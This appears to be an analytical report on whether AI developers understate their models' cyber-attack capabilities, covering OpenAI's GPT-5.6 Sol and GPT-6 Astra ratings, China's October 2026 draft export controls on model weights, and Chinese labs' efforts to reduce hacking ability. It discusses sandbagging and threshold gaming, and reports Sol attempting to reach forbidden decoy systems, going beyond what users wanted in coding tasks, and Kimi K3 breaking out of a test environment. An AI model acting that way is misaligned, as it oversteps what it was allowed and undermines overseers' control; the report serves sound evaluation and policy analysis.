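OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5. The model came in three sizes, the largest of which is Sol. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance. It also said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials, but that this arrangement should not become the long-term default. The public release followed on 9 July.

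OpenAI rated all three sizes High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the top level in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can create working attacks on previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

On 21 July the newsletter ChinaTalk published *China's Mythos Moment*, a piece of speculative fiction about how Beijing might react if a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. In a caption under an invented graph, ChinaTalk noted that GPT-5.6 was worse than Mythos at exploiting software flaws, claimed that OpenAI would once have waited until it could beat Mythos, and concluded: "Now, sandbagging is the meta!" In gaming slang, the meta is the strategy that currently works best. The line was a joke, and ChinaTalk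 offered no evidence about OpenAI's intentions.

The suspicion is still worth testing because OpenAI had a plausible motive and published a good deal of data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes results from two outside testers, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The table compares Sol with OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
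| Expert-level hacking exercises | AISI | 95% | 85% |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | AISI | Completed in 7 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| "Doing Life", a simulated network with more defences | AISI | Reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 |
| FrontierCyber, attacks on real products | Irregular | Solved 19 of 197 | 11 of 205 |
| CyScenarioBench, long multi-stage operations | Irregular | 28% average success | About 25% |
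| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Irregular | 91% | 92% |

AISI found a clear improvement, while Irregular judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The largest gap in the table, on The Last Ones, comes from only ten attempts per model, of which Sol completed seven and GPT-5.5 two. If the models were equally good, Sol would account for at least seven of the nine successes about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

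FrontierCyber is the closest of these tests to real attacks. It uses ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the testers don't tell the model where to look, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Sol solved about 10% of the challenges and none of the nine in the hardest group.

These outside results don't compare Sol with Mythos, but OpenAI did so on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI said Sol was "competitive with Mythos Preview" and produced about a third as much text. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's April model, so Sol could match it and still be weaker than Mythos 5. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz concluded from the system card for Sol's preview that Sol was a substantial improvement on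 GPT-5.5 but "still short of Mythos". ChinaTalk's premise that Sol was the weaker model is therefore plausible, although OpenAI's comparison suggests a smaller gap than the joke implied.

### A weaker model, a schedule or a strategy

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI released the best model it had ready, and it wasn't as good at hacking as Anthropic's. The outside tests fit this. Irregular found that Sol still had trouble with well-defended targets and with coordinating an attack, and AISI never saw it complete Doing Life. But these tests could not rule out that OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be worse at hacking, as some developers do, because the testers would have seen the same low scores. (METR's separate measurement of Sol is disputed.)

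OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to wait. Terra, the mid-sized model in the GPT-5.6 family, roughly matched GPT-5.5 at half the price. Most customers who wanted cheaper coding help would not have cared whether Sol beat Mythos at attacking browsers. Fable 5 was still offline on 26 June, which made it a good time to show customers an alternative, though OpenAI had presumably planned the launch before the controls began.

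ChinaTalk's idea that OpenAI used to hold models back until they led the field is doubtful. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, for example, even though it mostly scored below the company's earlier reasoning models on tests of dangerous capability.

The third explanation is that OpenAI deliberately positioned Sol as less threatening. It emphasised that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, which is what a company would want officials to hear two weeks after the Anthropic letter. The test results suggest that the statement is true, but emphasising it could still be strategic disclosure.

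OpenAI's marketing is hard to reconcile with a plan to understate Sol's capabilities. It called Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity and compared it with Mythos. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, about OpenAI's programme for security professionals, advertised Sol's results as state of the art. Sol's rating below Critical also spared OpenAI little. The government still asked for a limited preview, and OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

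There is no published evidence that OpenAI intended to understate Sol's capabilities, though it remains possible. Supporting the charge would require evidence that OpenAI left out better results it already had or secretly weakened the model. This could come from an internal message about the choice of test settings or a former employee's account.

### How firmly OpenAI ruled out Critical

OpenAI could also have underestimated Sol in good faith. It based its rule-out mainly on a test called VulnLMP, in which the model spends days looking for flaws in real, widely used software. OpenAI gave Sol a lot of computing time and required independent proof of any attack Sol claimed to have found. Sol found promising flaws in well-defended programs, including one that it took further than GPT-5.5 had, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

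That is a better explanation than the one-sentence rule-outs in some earlier system cards, because OpenAI says what Sol failed to do and how this relates to the definition of Critical. OpenAI also calls the test results a lower bound, as it did with GPT-4.5's.

In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training in security work. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI researchers used the model to find two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. In June OpenAI had supported its rule-out by saying that Sol did not produce a complete attack on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

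The two statements are compatible because OpenAI had trained the August model further and people were directing it, while the Critical definition requires a model to work without human help. OpenAI repeated that Sol was High and below Critical. But the V8 result shows how much a few weeks of specialised work could add to a model that OpenAI had just ruled below Critical. Sol's July scores were not a ceiling, and OpenAI had warned against treating them as one.

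OpenAI's description of Sol's behaviour looks more open to criticism. The July card reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, but that "absolute rates remain low". The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in later tests with difficult tasks, Sol tried to reach forbidden decoy systems 56% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards. The July figures came from different tests and may have been accurate, but few people who read "low" in July would have expected 56% in any test.

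### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, four weeks after Sol's public release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. The company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It said it was disclosing this to be transparent with the public and security experts. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI did not specify which part of the Critical definition Astra might meet, but it was taking steps to keep the model off the public internet.

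OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Days later, the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber features for a small group of testers.

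OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose access to its best models in June. In August, it still volunteered that its next model might be more dangerous than any it had rated before. The evidence was not yet conclusive, and OpenAI could have said nothing and kept testing. Its disclosure is strong evidence against the idea that developers had learned to keep quiet for fear of regulators.

The announcement also makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI had understated Sol's capabilities. But a developer might understate a model near the threshold, where its classification is debatable, and still be honest about one that is clearly above it. OpenAI may also have been more willing to acknowledge that a model was dangerous in August because its circumstances had changed.

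### What made candour affordable

OpenAI may have been willing to call Astra Critical mainly because it could still sell the model with the dangerous ability restricted. Most customers wanted Astra for other work and could use a version that refused advanced hacking requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol, according to The National CIO Review. OpenAI would have lost far more by admitting the rating if that had meant keeping the whole model off the market.

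OpenAI also had less to gain from a low rating for Astra, because its models' attack on Hugging Face in July made some of the precautions necessary anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment. The company paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and network controls. After the attack, it would have needed many of these measures even if it had rated Astra High.

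A low rating would also have been risky. Security researchers would have started probing Astra as soon as they got access, and an ability to break into well-defended systems is hard to hide from them. If Astra had then caused another incident, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had told the public that the model was less dangerous. Both the chance of detection and the penalty in the earlier formula had risen.

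The "Critical" rating also benefited OpenAI. It could work as an advertisement to governments and security companies that OpenAI had a very powerful tool for finding flaws in their systems, which it could already offer them through the Daybreak programme. This doesn't make the rating insincere, but it means OpenAI gave up less by being honest than the word "Critical" suggests.

Anthropic had also restricted the dangerous features in its public version and kept the stronger version for trusted partners, but it still lost both for a time because officials doubted the safeguards. A developer risks less by being candid about a model's capabilities when it can persuade the government, as well as its customers, that the public version is safe.

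A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reserve the hacking features for approved testers or send risky requests to a weaker system. If it admits that the model is dangerous, it may have to keep the weights private or train the hacking ability out before release. An open-weight developer therefore has more to lose from a high rating than OpenAI did with Astra.

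## China's draft export rules of October 2026

China's leading AI developers publish the weights of most of their models. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed treating the weights of the largest and strongest models as controlled technology. The proposal would make 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A large model would require an export licence if it met any one of three tests, based on training compute, size and rank.

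### What would need a licence

Twenty-three of the 40 additions concern AI. Six are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The entry for large models covers their "core technology", which includes weights, important versions saved during training (checkpoints), source code, architecture design, and methods for training a model better or running it faster. A developer that has published its weights could still need a licence to share the code that produced them.

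Under a separate entry, a developer would need a licence to export a model that it trained on "important" data and offers as a service. Chinese regulators class data as important if a leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The developer would not need a licence if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and it met several other conditions, including that the model does not reproduce the important data. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens. Nobody can check that share from the finished weights alone, so it may be the easiest figure in the draft to understate.

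The Straits Times described size and rank as tests for models trained on important data, which would make the rule much narrower. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats the entries on important data and core technology as independent, and adds that the exceptions for important data do not apply to core technology. The law firm's reading is more likely to be right because it goes through the Chinese text entry by entry.

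Some of the other entries depend on test scores. Akin lists a licence requirement for systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes a system catches). A company could stay below that threshold by testing its detector on harder fakes and truthfully reporting 97%. Developers of large models can't do the same, because none of the three tests relies on scores the developer produces itself.

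### Which routes abroad count as exports

A company can let foreigners use a model without giving them the technology behind it. In the Q&A that IT之家 reprinted, the Commerce Ministry said that what matters is whether restricted technology leaves China. The table applies the ministry's answers to the usual ways of selling or sharing a model that meets one of the tests.

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
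|---|---|
| Through a programming interface (API), app, website or online software service | Not an export of model technology |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of model technology |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| On a customer's servers abroad | Export, licence needed |
| As open weights published after the rule takes effect | Export, with an automatic licence |
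| As open weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The burden would be heaviest for a developer that delivers weights privately, for example to a foreign bank running the model on its own machines. A developer that sells only access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, would need no licence, whatever its model's size. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the automatic licences for open-weight releases would also cover joint research using foreign resources and computing centres that Chinese companies run abroad.

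These options weaken the motive for understatement. A developer with a 3-trillion-parameter model could announce its size and still reach foreign customers through an API. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the automatic licences as settled until the ministry publishes the final catalogue and its procedures. Until then, a developer that plans to publish its weights has to allow for officials being slower or stricter than the ministry has suggested.

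### Registration now, licences later

Effective immediately and until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies before making them. This includes exports already under way, according to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases.

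The rule on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reversed the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk (2026) expects that a similar sale would need an export licence under the new rules, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe registration, which is not a form of permission, as a way for the ministry to learn which exports are taking place and to guard against risks. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a report by a Hong Kong financial news service, lists the main information that companies must supply: the technology's exporter, recipient, destination and purpose, and the value of the export. The list does not include compute, parameters or rank.

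Since exporters judge for themselves whether they must register, a developer that wanted to understate its model could privately conclude that the model was below all three thresholds and file nothing, without inventing a figure. The ministry would then have no figure to check. An honest developer might also fail to register, since Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register. The form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-weight releases, since these have no buyer to name.

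The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, did the same. The later article is weak evidence, because it refers to the consultation in the present tense and the firm may have written it weeks earlier. On the available evidence, registration is still the only new duty in force.

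### A compute line that no Chinese model had reached

The draft's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI estimates that the largest used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate would have to be five times too low for the model to qualify. If compute grew fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, a developer would need about 14 months to reach the threshold.

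Chinese developers keep training compute low by favouring mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula for training compute, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 12 times the number of tokens DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

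American chip policy may keep Chinese companies below China's threshold for longer. Since 19 November, US rules have required licences aimed at Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside the United States. The US licensing threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A company could rent capacity in several places or use Chinese chips, as Alibaba says it is doing for its next Qwen model, but either would probably be slower or more expensive than unrestricted access.

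The compute test therefore gives Chinese developers almost no reason to understate compute at present. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a surprisingly low compute figure in 2027, hiding its use of restricted American chips will be at least as plausible a motive as avoiding the export catalogue.

### Two trillion parameters, and how to count them

In October, Epoch counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. ChinaTalk considers size a much better guide than compute to which Chinese models are strongest, because compute understates how capable mixture-of-experts models are. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.AI had models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expected their next releases to exceed 2 trillion.

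Commentators take the limit to mean total parameters, which is sensible because a limit on active parameters would cover no known Chinese model. But the descriptions of the draft don't say how parameters should be counted, and counts of the same model can differ. DeepSeek gave the size of DeepSeek-V3 as 671 billion parameters, while the published files held 685 billion because they included an extra module for predicting several tokens at once. A similar 2% difference could decide whether the limit covers a model close to 2 trillion parameters. The ministry would also have to say whether a product that sends requests to two separate models of 1.5 trillion parameters each counts as one model or two.

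A developer can reduce a model's total parameter count without changing the amount of computation per token. Suppose a laboratory designs a model with 40 billion shared parameters and 400 experts of 6 billion each, and the model uses eight experts at a time. It has 2.44 trillion parameters in total, of which 88 billion are active. If the laboratory cuts the number of experts to 320, the total falls to 1.96 trillion, but the active count stays at 88 billion. Training either version on the same data takes the same amount of compute. The smaller version would probably store less knowledge and score somewhat lower, but perhaps few customers would notice.

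ChinaTalk predicted this kind of threshold design, but nobody has shown that a laboratory has used it. Lying about a model's size would be harder, because the exports most in need of a licence give someone abroad the weights, and anyone with the weights can count the parameters.

### A top-ten place on somebody's list

The third test is whether a model ranks in the world top ten. The draft accepts public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. It lists five measures (overall performance, specialised ability, usage, safety and training efficiency) and allows others. But it does not specify any ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree because they use different tests and scoring methods. If officials accepted three rankings for each of the five measures, there would be 150 top-ten places, although many models would hold several.

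Kimi K3 shows how quickly a model's rank can change. When Moonshot published its weights in July, the model ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). By September it had fallen to ninth as rivals improved, though the published model had not changed. Falling two more places would have taken it out of that index's top ten, but Moonshot would have gained nothing, because the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would still have met the size test.

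A developer would also gain little by making modest claims about a model that many people use. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes how much text each model handles. In the last full week of November, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 handled the most, about 100 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). Tencent's Hy4 flash came second with 26.6 trillion. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that Hy4 flash has 224 billion parameters, about a ninth of the Chinese limit, and is priced at 0.5 yuan per million input tokens.

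Tencent could truthfully describe Hy4 flash as a small, cheap model for routine work and leave it out of every benchmark table. The model would still rank second in the world on this list, because OpenRouter measures customer usage. To leave the top ten, Tencent would have to raise the price or turn customers away, which would cost far more than applying for a licence.

Usage rankings are still a crude measure. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was ninth that week with less than 2% of the tokens. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. Tencent says its AI agent, WorkBuddy, handles 100 trillion tokens a day, which would be nearly three times OpenRouter's weekly total. A developer whose customers mostly use its own app could have one of the most popular models in the world without appearing on the list, and it could decide whether to publish its own usage figures.

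OpenRouter also ranks different versions of a model separately. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was third that week, behind the version with "1017" in its name. If officials ranked versions separately too, a developer near the bottom of the top ten could split a model's traffic between two version names and perhaps push both out of the top ten. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

A developer that reports very little training compute moves its model further below 10^26 FLOP, but also makes the model look more efficient, which could put it in the top ten of the efficiency ranking. Publicising a low training cost, as DeepSeek did for V3, would therefore work against a company that wanted to avoid the rule. Under the safety ranking, a developer could need a licence because it made its model safer than its rivals'.

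The table applies the three tests to five models. The ministry has not said which lists count, so an entry for rank shows only that the model has appeared on some list.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Below, by estimate | Above: 2.8 trillion | Third overall in July, ninth in September |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | Below, by estimate | Below | First in usage in late November |
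| Hy4 flash | Almost certainly below | Below: 224 billion | Second in usage in late November |
| GLM-5.4 | No estimate | Below: 750 billion | Not yet clear |
| GLM-5.5, unreleased | No estimate | Above, if built as designed: about 3 trillion | No rank before release |

Kimi K3 meets two of the tests, but Moonshot could keep distributing it. The company published the weights, a technical report and key parts of the training infrastructure in July, so the exemption for public technology would cover them. Moonshot would need a licence only to export core technology it has kept private.

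### GLM-5.4: a small model with a large claim

The size test has a serious weakness if GLM-5.4, released in late November, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Z.AI is the only source for that claim, and it has an obvious reason to say that size doesn't matter, because its model is smaller than its rivals' models.

The draft probably did not determine the model's size. The Business Times reports that Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, so the company had probably chosen that size before 16 October. A laboratory designing a model to stay under the limit would also have little reason to stop at 750 billion parameters when it could have gone to 1.9 trillion.

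Z.AI's claim is the opposite of understatement. If independent tests confirm it, GLM-5.4 could enter a top ten and need a licence that its size alone would not require. The company evidently either expected the gains in sales and reputation to outweigh the possible paperwork or did not consider the rule.

### Rushing, withholding and waiting

Developers do have the incentive ChinaTalk saw to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, but it is modest. An open-weight developer that waits can expect an automatic licence, so publishing early helps only if the final rule turns out harsher. Because training a large model takes months, the developer would also need one that is nearly ready.

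The timing of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 is more likely a coincidence than a sign of rushing, although the number in its name suggests 17 October, the day after the announcement. DeepSeek could not have trained the model overnight, and the model did not have more than 2 trillion parameters, which would have given the company a reason to hurry.

GLM-5.5 would be a better candidate for a rushed release because of its size, but Z.AI missed the planned date. According to The Business Times, one person who spoke to Reuters blamed the delay partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation and said US limits on computing power could lengthen it. The dispute over distillation had been growing for months. On 8 September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was common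 practice and that Washington was politicising it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化*.

The explanation for the delay depends on a single anonymous source, and a company that has fallen behind may prefer to blame its rivals. Still, it makes more sense than a regulatory motive. A developer that wanted to avoid the draft rules would try to finish GLM-5.5 sooner or make it smaller. In late November, people familiar with the model still said it had roughly 3 trillion parameters. It may have been too late for Z.AI to change the design, since a new size could mean repeating much of the training.

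Alibaba's handling of its Qwen weights is harder to interpret. In July it previewed Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, without publishing the weights, but said it would release them soon. Keeping weights private is useful under the draft because selling access through an API does not count as an export. But Alibaba also had commercial reasons to withhold them, since companies that keep their best weights private can charge for every use. It had already offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in September 2025, more than a year before the draft. Alibaba also disclosed the new model's size, so withholding the weights did not make Qwen3.8 look smaller.

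The ministry says it sought the main companies' views before the announcement, so Alibaba or Moonshot could have known in the summer that limits were coming. This makes it harder to dismiss a regulatory motive for releases before 16 October, but it isn't evidence of one. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July with a parameter count well over the future limit of 2 trillion, and Alibaba announced plans for even larger models in September. If either company knew about that limit, it doesn't seem to have been trying to stay under it.

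### What developers did in the first weeks

Several of the models released after the announcement were small. On 12 November Baidu, whose ERNIE 5.0 is over the 2-trillion-parameter limit, released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview with 280 billion parameters, and Tencent released Hy4 flash four days later. Both models are less than a sixth of the permitted size. A developer responding to the limit would be expected to stop just short of it, so these sizes don't suggest a retreat from it. Chinese developers were competing more on cost and post-training, according to Global Times, and small models are cheaper to run. Companies also use "flash" for the faster, cheaper members of a model family, so Baidu's release does not show that it has given up on large models.

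The clearest evidence of a response to the draft is a 22 October post from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, which IT之家 relayed in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The post said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and had completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the new system worked smoothly, and the report does not identify the models.

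If the account is accurate, the two companies did the opposite of what a theory of understatement predicts. By Epoch's estimates, neither had released a model above the compute or size limit, so they could have relied on those two tests and argued that the rule on rankings was too vague to apply. They may have registered because of that rule, because of another entry in the catalogue, or to avoid trouble with the ministry. Registering also took little time, since the companies had finished the process and released their technology within six days of the announcement.

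## Models released with reduced cyber ability

A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with strong hacking skills can delay the release, keep the weights private, or train the model to be worse at hacking. Chinese developers did all three in 2026. In August, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Moonshot AI and Tencent had reduced their models' offensive abilities. In April, Anthropic said it had tried to do the same with Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model.

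A developer understates a model's cyber ability when it claims to have reduced that ability but has reason to know the model still has it. A real reduction that the developer describes accurately is threshold design.

### Removed, refused or unelicited

A test may ask a model to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The model may fail because it never learned the skill or because training removed it. It may also have the skill but refuse, or try and fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

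| Reason for the low score | What the tester sees | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability missing | The model tries and fails | The score stays low with better tools, more attempts and no safeguards |
| Ability refused | The model declines, or a filter blocks the request | A version without safeguards scores higher |
| Ability not elicited | The model tries and fails | The score rises with better tools or more attempts |

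Testers can recognise most refusals and count them separately. It is much harder to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the test failed to elicit it, because a single test gives the same result in both cases.

Poor elicitation can lower a score a lot. In July, Tencent (2026) ran Z.AI's GLM-5.1 on CyberGym, a set of 1,506 tasks that require a model to reproduce software flaws. The model solved 84.0% of them inside Tencent's own security system, which coordinates several AI agents. Z.AI had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Tencent had an interest in showing that its system worked well, but the 15-point gap means that Z.AI's score, though reported in good faith, was well below what the model could do.

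### Claude Opus 4.7: a reduction without a baseline

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. Bathgate reports in *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities* that Anthropic said it had tried during training to reduce the model's cyber ability "differentially", or more than its other abilities. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests. The Decoder described the model as the first test of Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards on weaker models before releasing stronger ones widely.

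A customer who gets no help with an exploit from Opus 4.7 can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. The personal blog jcmunera warned security workers that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests Opus 4.6 had accepted.

The same blog gives CyberGym scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview, and calls the gap intentional. Anthropic said only that it had experimented with reducing the ability, not how well the experiment worked. It also conceded, in a chart described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), that Mythos Preview was the stronger model in general, so much or all of the ten-point gap could come from that difference. To isolate the effect of the reduction, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction.

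Comparing the model with its predecessor gives a better hint of whether the reduction worked. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the new model was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but about the same in cybersecurity. Better coding usually makes a model better at hacking, so a large gain in coding with a flat cyber score is what we would expect if the reduction had worked. But the score could also have stayed flat because the cyber tests depended on skills that had not improved.

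Concealment is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic was saying publicly at the time that it had a model far better at hacking. Anthropic also did not reduce cyber ability as a general policy, and a later system card reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. A company that does not release its weights can restrict access and block requests instead of reducing a model's abilities, although the June controls on Mythos 5 showed that officials may not trust those measures.

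### Kimi K3.1 Pro: lower than it would have been, higher than before

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the release as the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Maier (2026) concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model used the same base as Kimi K3 and differed mainly in its later training.

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found during development that material about hacking had entered two stages of training. One was mid-training, which trains a model on a more selective set of text after it has learned from a very large one. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both stages and kept the general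 coding material.

Moonshot then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar model trained without these measures. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the other model 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The difference suggests that the filtering had some effect. A comparison like this is missing for Opus 4.7.

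The effect was modest. Moonshot truthfully said that it had curbed K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, on Moonshot's measure. The filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but a user can try again. If the model had an 81% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would succeed within two attempts 1 − 0.19^2, or about 96%, of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a second attempt would help less than that. Still, the reduction was smaller than the gap Tencent found between two ways of running GLM-5.1, though on a different test.

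Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It acknowledged that K3.1 Pro could still find flaws, but said the model was worse at this than other advanced models, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026). The limit Moonshot set itself rises whenever a competitor releases a better hacking model. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish a model that matches the best of them and still meet its stated aim, even though attackers could then use that ability without a company monitoring them.

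The announcement came eight days after China proposed to ban exports of certain attack tools. Ding and Anderson present the reductions in Chinese models' hacking ability as following that proposal, which makes a regulatory motive plausible. But Moonshot could hardly have filtered the data, trained the model and compared it with an unfiltered version in eight days. It may have expected the rule, since the ministry had consulted the main companies in advance. Even so, reducing the model's hacking ability would not have exempted it from the draft's size test.

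Moonshot also had a reason unrelated to the draft. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. It did not attack other companies' websites, but researchers said the breakout showed that the model lacked adequate controls.

### Independent tests of the previous Kimi model

The independent figures are for Kimi K3, which American and British government testers ran on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

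K3 never ran code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average, according to TechInformed. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards, so refusals did not lower those models' scores. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its score of zero suggests that it lacked the ability or that the tests failed to elicit it. The testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how K3 was hosted, which made their overall estimate of its ability less certain.

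Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was substantially more reliable in long operations than the open-weight models the firm had tested before. In some runs, K3 showed skill at vulnerability research but did not achieve a confirmed security breach.

Outside testers could use these results as a baseline for K3.1 Pro. If the new model scored well above 32% on ExploitBench, Moonshot's filtering would have slowed the improvement without stopping it. Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and until then, as Maier pointed out, nobody outside the company could check its numbers. No independent test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability appears to have come out by early December. Even with the weights, outsiders can't reproduce the 81.0% result unless Moonshot shares its internal test.

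### Hy4: a list of what Tencent left out

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the cybersecurity material in the model's training data to "defensive" content and filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. Tencent cited the risks of advanced cyber and biological abilities. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that month that models' cyber ability would reach a point where it could do real harm.

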